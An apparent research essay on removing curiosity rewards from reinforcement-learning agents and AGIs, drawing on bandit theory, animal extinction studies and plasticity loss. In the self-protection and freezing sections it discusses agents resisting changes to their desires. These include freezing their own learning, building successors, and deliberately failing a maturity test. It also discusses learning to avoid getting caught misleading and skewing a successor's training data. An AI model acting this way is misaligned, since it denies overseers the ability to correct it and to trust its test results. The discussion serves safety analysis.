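The zero-curiosity policy also benefited from what the curious policies had learned. In Private Eye, a detective game, it scored about 100,000 points, against 32,500 for a similar agent trained without a curiosity reward. But in Breakout it scored 533, against 838 for the agent trained without curiosity. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that features learned for curiosity interfered with the zero-curiosity policy, since all 32 policies shared a network. In Montezuma's Revenge, the most curious policy scored higher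 than the zero-curiosity policy, because getting past the first level takes many moves that bring no quick reward.

Agent57, the successor to Never Give Up, uses separate networks to estimate the value of task reward and curiosity reward. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) shows the benefit in a test environment, a room of 15 by 15 squares containing one coin. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. The best policy without curiosity goes straight to the coin, while a curious one avoids it and visits every other square. With a single network, the policy without curiosity got worse at finding the coin as the designers raised the weight on curiosity for the other policies. With separate networks, it was much more robust to increases in that weight.

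Agent57 also adjusts how much weight the curiosity reward gets. At the start of each game, a small program picks one of the 32 policies, favouring those that have recently earned the most task reward. Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, compared with 51 for Never Give Up.

This program is a simple test of maturity, and its choices suggest there is no single right time to remove curiosity. In four games, including Gravitar and James Bond, it began with exploratory policies and moved to less curious ones as training went on. In another, Hero, it generally chose a high weight on curiosity throughout. The test works because each game ends with a score and the agent can play again. But an AGI's investigations might take years to produce results, and a mistake in removing its curiosity could be hard to notice.

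### What the value function keeps

The agent in the hallway of closed doors learned to value unfamiliar rooms because each one gave it a curiosity reward of 1. After enough doors, its weight on "unfamiliar" is practically 1. If the designers now remove the reward and the learning rate is still 0.1, each new door changes the weight by

w ← w + 0.1 × (0 − w)

so after n doors the weight is 0.9ⁿ. It falls to 0.35 after 10 doors and just below 0.1 after 22.

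It won't fall to zero if looking into rooms is sometimes useful. If each look earns an average of 0.3 in task reward, the weight settles at 0.3:

| After the curiosity reward stops | After 10 doors | After 22 doors | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking earns nothing | 0.35 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Looking earns 0.3 in task reward | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| The value function no longer learns | 1 | 1 | 1 |

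Byrnes hopes for the outcome in the second row, because the agent ends up valuing investigation about as much as investigation helps. A capable agent would also learn which doors are worth opening. The weight also stays at 1 if the agent never opens another unfamiliar door, since it then has no experience that could lower the weight.

The weight can stop falling if the agent has other work to do. Suppose it can deliver a parcel worth 0.5 instead of opening a door. It will open seven more doors, which lowers the weight to 0.48. It then delivers parcels for as long as there are any, and because it opens no doors in that time, the weight stays at 0.48. To its designers, the agent would seem to have lost interest in exploring, but it would start opening doors again on the first day without parcels.

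The agent is also slow to correct its value estimates during long projects. Temporal-difference learning compares each estimate with the next one. If an agent spends ten years building a particle accelerator, it will find no error for most of that time, because each step leads to another situation it values highly. The first error comes when the accelerator produces a discovery and no reward follows.

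Designers could avoid some of this by fading the reward while training continues. If they lower it by 0.01 per door over 100 doors, the weight stays about 0.1 above the reward, so it is about 0.1 when the reward reaches zero. This may be why schedules work as well as they do in small puzzles, where agents keep practising throughout the decline. An AGI that had mostly finished training before its curiosity reward disappeared would get much less practice.

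A reaction can also keep itself going. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a circuit that learns to predict an innate reaction and can also trigger it. If the thought of spiders makes someone's heart race, the racing heart matches the prediction, so nothing corrects it. Encountering thousands of harmless spiders may not remove the fear without carefully planned exposure therapy. If an AGI's sense of interest worked like this, expecting to find something interesting would produce the signal that confirmed the expectation. The prediction error would then be zero at every door, and the weight would stay at 1 even with learning still switched on.

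### Extinction and habit in animals

When a learned response fades because its reward has stopped, psychologists call this *extinction*. It is less complete in animals than in the formula. Ivan Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating at a signal that no longer led to food. After a rest they salivated at it again, though less than before, which is called *spontaneous recovery*. Rats that learn to fear a sound in one cage and lose the fear in another often fear it again when they return to the first. The usual explanation is that extinction mostly suppresses the old learning with new learning instead of erasing it.

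In the formula, a weight of 0.098 stays at 0.098 however long the agent rests and wherever it goes. A large neural network might behave more like the rats. Samyak Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that when they trained small language models further to remove an ability, the ability was often only hidden, and a little more training brought it back. An AGI could lose interest in useless discoveries in the laboratory and regain it elsewhere.

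Animals are also slower to give up when a reward used to come only some of the time, whereas the formula predicts that they would give up sooner. An agent rewarded at half of its doors has a weight of about 0.5, which falls below 0.1 after only 16 unrewarded doors instead of 22. The animals' persistence makes sense if they have to work out whether the reward has stopped, because a run of failures is weaker evidence to an animal that is used to failing. A curious agent would also be used to failing, since many of its investigations would turn up nothing new.

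Some behaviour continues even when an animal no longer wants the result. In experiments that Christopher Adams reported in 1982, rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and then learned to associate the sugar with illness. Rats that had pressed 100 times for sugar now pressed less, but those that had pressed 500 times continued much as before. The longer training seems to have turned pressing into a *habit*, which the rats carried out regardless of the result. Extra training has often failed to produce the same effect in people.

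An AGI might keep a habit of investigating things after it stopped wanting discoveries. The habit would waste some time, but it would be less dangerous than a lasting desire for discoveries. A habit repeats what the agent has done before, whereas an agent that wants discoveries can think of new ways to get them.

### An agent that protects its curiosity

An agent could try to protect its love of discovery by deliberately leaving some things untried, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes for fear of addiction. He also gives the example of someone leading a years-long project to prevent nuclear war, who would refuse a drug that would make them blissfully content with the world as it is.

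This strategy works poorly for a curious agent. A person can avoid cigarettes and still have everything they currently want, but an agent that avoided unfamiliar doors to protect its love of discovery would make no discoveries. It would do better to stop its value function from learning. Suppose the hallway agent has 1,000 days left and can open one door or deliver one parcel each day. If its value function keeps learning, it will open seven doors and then deliver parcels for 993 days. By its present desires, a discovery is worth 1 and a parcel 0.5, so the total is 503.5. If it could set its learning rate to zero, it would open a door every day, for a total of 1,000.

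*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* lists two alternatives to changing the learning rate directly. The agent could build a successor with different rules for updating its desires, or give itself a way to inspect each update and undo it before it takes effect. People have no comparable options, because brain surgery is much harder than editing code.

The test of maturity could also fail for this reason. An agent that knew it would lose its curiosity reward by passing could do badly on purpose. The risk is greatest for the kind of agent Byrnes proposes to test, because the self-understanding that would let it manage without a curiosity drive would also help it protect that drive.

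Byrnes doesn't think self-protection is inevitable, because an agent can have other desires that lead it to accept a change or even seek one out. For example, if it wanted its designers to be able to correct it, it might let them remove its curiosity. Self-protection can also help the designers if the agent is protecting a wish to help people.

### Why freezing desires is too crude

A designer might try to prevent unwanted changes in the agent's desires by freezing the value function at some point in training. The desires would then stop adapting to mistakes in the reward function. The world model would keep learning, because an AGI that couldn't learn about the world would be of little use.

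Curiosity makes it hard to choose when to freeze the value function. Freezing it as soon as the reward disappears would leave the hallway agent's weight at 1 permanently. Waiting for the weight to fade would also give the agent time to learn to exploit other mistakes in its reward function.

Byrnes has a more general reason to think a single freeze won't work. Machine-learning engineers often stop training early because a model tends to learn the simple, general pattern first and the accidental details of its data later. Early stopping would help here if the desire the designers intended were simpler than the alternatives, but he sees no reason to expect that. He thinks an agent would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because other people's annoyance is directly connected to its being caught. Its desires would be wrong from the first update, so there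 would be no good moment to stop.

A frozen agent also has trouble with anything new. Its idea of "helping people" is a set of associations that may no longer fit together when new technology creates unfamiliar situations. People handle such cases by imagining them and noticing how they feel, which draws on their innate social drives. An agent without those drives might form a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the old idea with new ones that it doesn't care about.

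Byrnes finds selective freezing more promising. In his account, human compassion works partly this way. The brain learns to recognise when it is thinking about another person, but it updates this recogniser only when someone is physically present. Most people therefore don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even when they would get away with it. Designers could let the value an agent places on discovery fall freely while protecting its concern for people. To do that, they would have to find the two desires inside the agent and tell them apart, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

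### Training a new agent on a curious agent's data

Designers could instead leave the curious agent as it is and train a replacement. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) tested a small version of this in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*. One policy explores and learns from the task reward and curiosity reward together. A second policy learns from the first one's experience, but with only the task reward included.

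One test was designed so that curiosity would conflict with the task. The agent walks along a hallway to a goal and earns more points by staying there, although there may be unvisited squares further on. In some of the harder tasks, the second policy reached high scores with up to 40 per cent fewer training episodes than the best ordinary curious agents. It was also less sensitive to the size of the curiosity reward and how fast it declined.

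The results varied widely between tasks. In the longest hallway, with rewards from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the second policy's average score during training was 0.97, compared with 0.64 for an ordinary curious agent. In a medium-sized version of the DeepSea grid, with rewards for rarely visited squares, the second policy averaged 0.65, while the ordinary agent averaged 0.94. Each average comes from only five runs. One version of the method, based on a different learning algorithm, did poorly in every hallway.

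Schäfer and colleagues blame much of the trouble on the difference between the two policies. A curious policy's records contain few examples of situations it seldom visits, even if the second policy would spend most of its time in them. One correction is to weight each action by how much more often the second policy would take it than the curious one. If the second policy would take an action 90 per cent of the time and the curious one takes it 1 per cent of the time, that action counts 90 times, so a few lucky or unlucky examples can dominate the training.

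They made learning steadier by penalising the two policies for behaving differently. This penalty partly defeats the purpose for a designer trying to remove curiosity, because it pulls the new policy back towards the curious one's behaviour. However, in a small DeepSea grid, the second policy learned to solve the task even when the first was rewarded only for curiosity and never scored well.

This approach avoids several difficulties with switching off the curiosity reward. The new agent has never received one, so its designers don't have to wait for a desire to fade or persuade the agent to give it up. The approach also avoids Byrnes's problem with beginners, because the new agent can learn from a large record of useful discoveries.

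Like the game-playing agents that kept collecting useless keys, the new agent might still come to value information for its own sake. Someone would also have to build the curious agent, keep it under control while it explored, and then retire it. If the curious agent was capable enough to understand what its records were for, it could choose experiences that would make its successor more like itself.

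A more ambitious version would give the new agent the old one's world model but train its value function from scratch. Byrnes expects an AGI's beliefs and desires to be closely connected but separate learned structures, so transferring only the beliefs would be possible in principle. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, expects a single structure that contains both. If he is right, copying the curious agent's knowledge could also copy its desire for discovery.

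### An experiment that would test persistence

No experiment has tested whether a general agent would still seek discoveries for their own sake after losing its curiosity reward. The studies of schedules and separate policies measured how quickly agents learned and how well they scored. To test this, researchers would have to measure what an agent would give up for a discovery that was no use to it.

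They could start with simulated agents that have a memory and a world model, and that deliver parcels in buildings with a new layout each time. There would be five groups:

| Group | Training |
|---|---|
| Curious | Keeps its curiosity reward throughout |
| Switched off | Loses the reward halfway through, then keeps learning |
| Frozen | Loses the reward halfway through, and its value function stops learning |
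| Replacement | Learns from the curious group's records, with task reward only |
| Never curious | Learns from human demonstrations and task reward |

Each agent would then see unfamiliar doors that it had good reason to believe were useless. To measure how much it valued discovery as an end in itself, the researchers would raise the number of points it had to give up to look inside until it stopped looking. Other doors would lead to useful maps, to check that the agent still looked for information that helped with deliveries.

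The researchers should repeat the test after a long period with no unfamiliar doors, and again in a kind of building where the agent had not lost its reward. If the amount the switched-off group would give up to open an unfamiliar door fell to the level of the never-curious group and stayed there in both repeats, removing the reward and waiting would work for agents like these. If the amount rose again in the new building, their curiosity had only been suppressed.

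A last test would let agents in the switched-off group freeze their own value functions when the reward disappeared. An agent would freeze its value function to protect its curiosity only if it could predict how further learning would change it. Simple agents probably couldn't, so they might let their curiosity fade when a more capable agent would not.

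## What a deployed agent loses when it stops exploring

An agent that no longer values discovery will waste less time on useless doors, but it may also miss things that matter to its task. How much it misses depends on what has stopped:

- If only the *curiosity reward* has stopped, the agent can still explore whenever it expects to benefit.
- If *exploratory action* has stopped, the agent always takes the option it currently rates highest, though it still learns from whatever happens.
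- If *learning* has stopped, because the designers froze the network or because the network can no longer change much, the agent can't make lasting use even of news that arrives unasked.

### An option that improves

Suppose a deployed agent chooses at every step between option A, which gives 0.6 points, and option B, which gives 0.4. At step 1,000, B's reward rises to 0.9 without the agent being told, and it stays there until the agent's work ends at step 10,000.

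Suppose option B yields 0.2 points less per step than option A for the first 1,000 steps, then 0.3 more for the remaining 9,000. An agent that tries B early on and never goes back forgoes 2,700 points after the change. An agent that tries B every 100 steps loses 2 points before the change and at most 30 more before it notices the change. Testing A equally often after switching to B would add about 27 to the loss. If B had never improved, a hundred trials would have lost only 20 points.

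A timer is enough to trigger the regular trials, and an ordinary curiosity reward might not have helped. Suppose the agent knows both payoffs, adds a bonus of 0.5/√N to each, where N is the number of times it has tried that option, and takes the option with the larger total. It tries B for the sixth time at about step 450 and doesn't try it again until about step 14,700. The gap is so long because the bonus favours unfamiliar options, and B is already familiar. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a bonus that suits this problem better, because it grows with the time since the agent last tried an action.

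Suppose instead that A falls to 0.1 while B stays at 0.4. An agent that never explores but still learns will notice almost immediately, because it is using A, but an agent that has stopped learning will keep using A and lose 2,700 points.

### When a trial could be the last

The case for regular trials weakens if a trial can destroy the agent. Suppose each trial of B has a small chance of ending all future reward, but B is safe once the agent has received a reward of 0.9 from it. The agent needs up to 11 trials to discover the change. If the trials were safe, an agent that kept exploring would collect about 8,670 points, compared with 6,000 if it never tried B again. Exploring stops being worthwhile when the chance of ruin reaches about 3.4 per cent per trial, which gives the agent about a one in three chance of being destroyed during its trials.

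That threshold applies only if B is certain to improve. If B has a one in ten chance of improving, and the agent keeps testing to the end when it doesn't, the threshold falls to about 0.09 per cent, because the agent would usually take a hundred risks and gain nothing.

In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study a more gradual kind of ruin. An agent has to stop when its losses use up its starting budget, like an investor who runs out of money or a medical trial that harms too many patients. They prove that no policy can keep its shortfall small relative to the number of steps, since even the best option can start with a losing streak. For example, if the best option wins 1 point 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses 1, the chance of eventual ruin is 13 per cent with a budget of 5 and about 0.03 per cent with a budget of 20.

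Riou and colleagues conclude that an agent should first exploit whatever looks good, then explore, then exploit again. Children explore first, but their parents provide the reserve that an agent has to build by exploiting. That reserve can cover ordinary losses from exploring, but it can't protect against a single fatal trial.

### The theory of changing payoffs

Mathematicians call such choices *bandit* problems, after slot machines. They measure *regret*, the gap between an agent's total payoff and what it would have earned by always taking the best option. When payoffs never change, regret under good methods grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, T.

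The problem is much harder when payoffs can change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that if the changes can be abrupt, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. The example of options A and B suggests why. If the agent expects to wait L steps for B to improve, and on average takes half the interval between trials to notice, it loses least by trying B about every √(4L/3) steps. For a wait of 1,000 steps, that is a trial every 37 steps and a loss of about 11 points. For a wait of 100,000 steps, it is a trial every 365 steps and a loss of about 110 points.

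Methods designed for a fixed world explore too little when the world changes. UCB, a standard method, adds an allowance for uncertainty to each option's average payoff and picks the option with the highest total. Over T steps in a fixed world, it tries inferior options only about log T times. Garivier and Moulines show that some change will therefore go unnoticed so long that regret reaches the order of T/log T. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 72,000, compared with 1,000 if regret grew as √T.

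Their simulation had three options that paid off 50, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. The third rose to 90 per cent at step 3,000 and fell back to 40 at step 5,000. UCB detected the rise quickly because it had tried the third option so few times that its estimate was still uncertain. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first option. It was still playing the third option and recording the poor results, but the earlier successes kept its average high. After 2,000 plays that succeed 90 per cent of the time, an agent that weighs all its experience equally needs 8,000 plays at 40 per cent to bring the average down to 50. Two versions of UCB that discounted or ignored old results adapted faster.

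Forgetting has a drawback too, because an agent with less data has less accurate estimates. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) analyses this trade-off for a broader class of changes and finds that regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3).

A changing world isn't always a reason to explore more. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example in which a player chooses between two coins and earns a dollar for each head. The first coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, but at every step it has a 99 per cent chance of being replaced by another coin, which may be of either kind. Tossing the second coin reveals which kind it is, but that information is usually worthless one step later. The best strategy is to toss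 only the first coin, which earns an average of 99 cents a step. Posterior sampling keeps investigating the second coin and earns at most 75 cents on average. Regular trials of B, by contrast, are worthwhile because B stays good for 9,000 steps.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Continued exploration won't help an agent whose network can no longer learn from what it finds. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks classified up to 88 per cent of images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they were learning little or no better than a simple linear model, although the tasks were no harder.

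They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. A standard reinforcement learning method did well until the first change and then got worse with each one. Even when friction stayed constant, the robot's performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing every attempt. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already found similar failures in agents that learned a sequence of Atari games.

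Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets a tiny share of the network's least-used units to random values throughout training. With this and a mild penalty on large weights, the robot largely kept its ability to learn. They conclude that lasting learning needs a source of random variation inside the network. A curiosity reward instead varies what the agent does.

Language models seem to have the problem in a milder form. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, and periodically tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at learning it. Doubling a model's size delayed the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight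 languages were mixed together, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes of language.

The fitted formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after training on about 1.8 trillion words and word-pieces. This prediction is an extrapolation, and the measured effects were small. It justifies testing long-running agents for a similar decline, but it is weak evidence that they will become unable to adapt.

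### Language models that stop trying alternatives

Rewarding a language model for correct answers makes it more likely to repeat a line of reasoning that worked. Repeating it earns more reward, and equally good alternatives become rarer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that stopped exploring as the entropy of its choices fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) gives a formula that researchers fitted to this kind of training:

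R = −a·exp(H) + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are positive constants. Performance can't rise above b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. A model that goes from an entropy of 1 to 0.1 has already made 94 per cent of the improvement available to it, and has little variety left to trade for more.

The loss shows up when a model gets many attempts at a problem. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and tested it on two difficult benchmarks. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, its success rate on a single attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

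They attribute this to where training effort goes. The model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If its true success rate on a problem is one in eight, it is practically certain to solve that problem at least once in 256 attempts, so further training on the problem can't make it newly solvable, but can still narrow the range of solutions.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) had taken such declines as evidence that this training adds no abilities the original model lacked. Chen and colleagues disagree, because when they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the model's 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. Training can therefore add some abilities while losing others, and the losses can hide the gains.

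The model may still be able to produce the solutions it has lost. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every valid solution. As one model's single-attempt success rose from 5.1 to 28.5 per cent, the share of valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7 to 11.1 per cent. For a second model, trained with a different algorithm, this share fell by 43 per cent.

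Most of the narrowing was in the first step. The first model could still complete some solutions that it now seldom started. Supplying the opening number and operation raised its completion rate for these from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. Mixing some of its weights with those from an earlier stage of training raised its coverage by 37 per cent without lowering single-attempt accuracy, whereas sampling more randomly lowered it.

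These losses matter for agents that search, because repeated attempts help most on problems the model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that most of the benefit of the fix it proposed came from preserving the model's ability to solve such problems, although it tested only one family of models on two mathematics benchmarks.

Researchers counter the collapse in several ways. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adds an exploration term to training and reports higher accuracy and more varied answers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes bonuses for final answers that a model has rarely given. However, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that simply rewarding entropy made it explode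 and made training unstable. The capped term in *Reasoning with Exploration* avoids some of this risk because it shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

All these bonuses apply during training. Developers typically freeze a language model's weights before release, so they could remove the bonus at that point and keep whatever variety it had preserved.

### Exploring without a curiosity drive

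The simplest substitute is for the agent to plan its own checks. With 9,000 steps left, it should test B if it sees even a 1 in 13,500 chance that B now pays 0.9, because it risks 0.2 points to gain 2,700. But if it is certain that payoffs never change, it will never test B, and like the shop owner who went back to $5 for good, it will get no evidence that it is wrong. Designers could have the agent keep a small doubt about whether old facts still hold. This doubt would be a belief, not a desire for discovery, but it would apply to everything the agent had learned, and the agent couldn't recheck it all.

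Planned checks also depend on the agent knowing how uncertain it should be, because an overconfident agent will see too little reason to check. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely also had less accurate confidence.

Simulation lets an agent try dangerous things safely and can reveal better ways of using facts that the designers already have, but it can't show that those facts are out of date. If the simulator's version of B still yields 0.4, running more trials will only confirm the old answer. A separate scouting system can explore the real world on the agent's behalf, but it will miss changes that affect only the places where the agent works. If the scout is itself curious and capable, it poses the same danger that the agent would have posed by exploring.

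Copies that share experience can each lose much less by exploring than a single agent would. A thousand agents could each test B once every 1,000 steps, staggered so that one tests it at each step. Each agent would then lose about 0.2 points before the change and 0.3 in noticing it, instead of up to 32. But the copies have to differ in what they try, because a thousand identical agents that always take the option they rate highest will all take A and learn nothing about B. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* suggests that simple random variation may be enough. Sharing experience doesn't reduce a danger to everyone, though. If each trial has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster for the whole world, the agents' thousand trials before the change have a 63 per cent chance of causing one.

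Periodic retraining can also bring an agent up to date. According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the network and train another from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars in computing for a large language model. This avoids the loss of learning ability, but records of an agent that only ever used A contain nothing about B's improvement, so someone has to collect that evidence first. If something changes soon after one retraining, the agent also won't be updated until the next.

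People may already know that B has improved, and asking them can be safer than trying B. But an agent that asks a mentor for help only in unfamiliar situations won't ask about B, because taking A for the thousandth time is familiar. It would have to ask at regular intervals, or people would have to tell it without being asked. Neither would help with changes that people haven't noticed.

To detect changes it has no reason to suspect, the agent therefore has to try some options without a specific reason. Designers can prompt these trials with a timer or a small amount of randomness, and can exclude actions that might cause irreversible harm. But a timer works through a list of known options, so it may never reach an option C that didn't exist during training, while a reward for novelty would draw the agent straight to it. Curiosity's advantage over these substitutes is clearest for new options,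 rather than for old ones that have changed.

### Whether competition would keep curiosity switched on

A developer whose rivals' agents adapt faster has a reason to keep anything that helps. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes expects that an AGI meant to compete with out-of-control AGIs, or to prevent them, would have to invent unfamiliar strategies, because caution and waiting for human approval wouldn't slow its opponents down.

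An agent can invent and try new strategies because they serve its task, without needing a curiosity reward. Byrnes thinks that an AGI could have very powerful capabilities even with limits on how its desires change. The competitive case for leaving curiosity on is therefore weaker than the case for leaving learning and exploration on. In the example with A and B, a timer captures almost all of the gain.

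Developers might still keep curiosity rewards because it is easier. Leaving an existing bonus in place takes no extra work, whereas a fleet that shares data, a staff of mentors or a good simulator takes money and time. A rival that expects many new options to appear might also get better results with a reward for novelty.

Competition has a worse effect when the harm from exploring falls on other people. Suppose that a disastrous trial of B also does damage worth a million points. If the developer bore all of the damage, trials would stop being worthwhile once each carried a risk of disaster of about one in 4,000, even if B was certain to improve. If the developer bore only 1 per cent of it, trials would remain worthwhile until the risk reached about one in 70.
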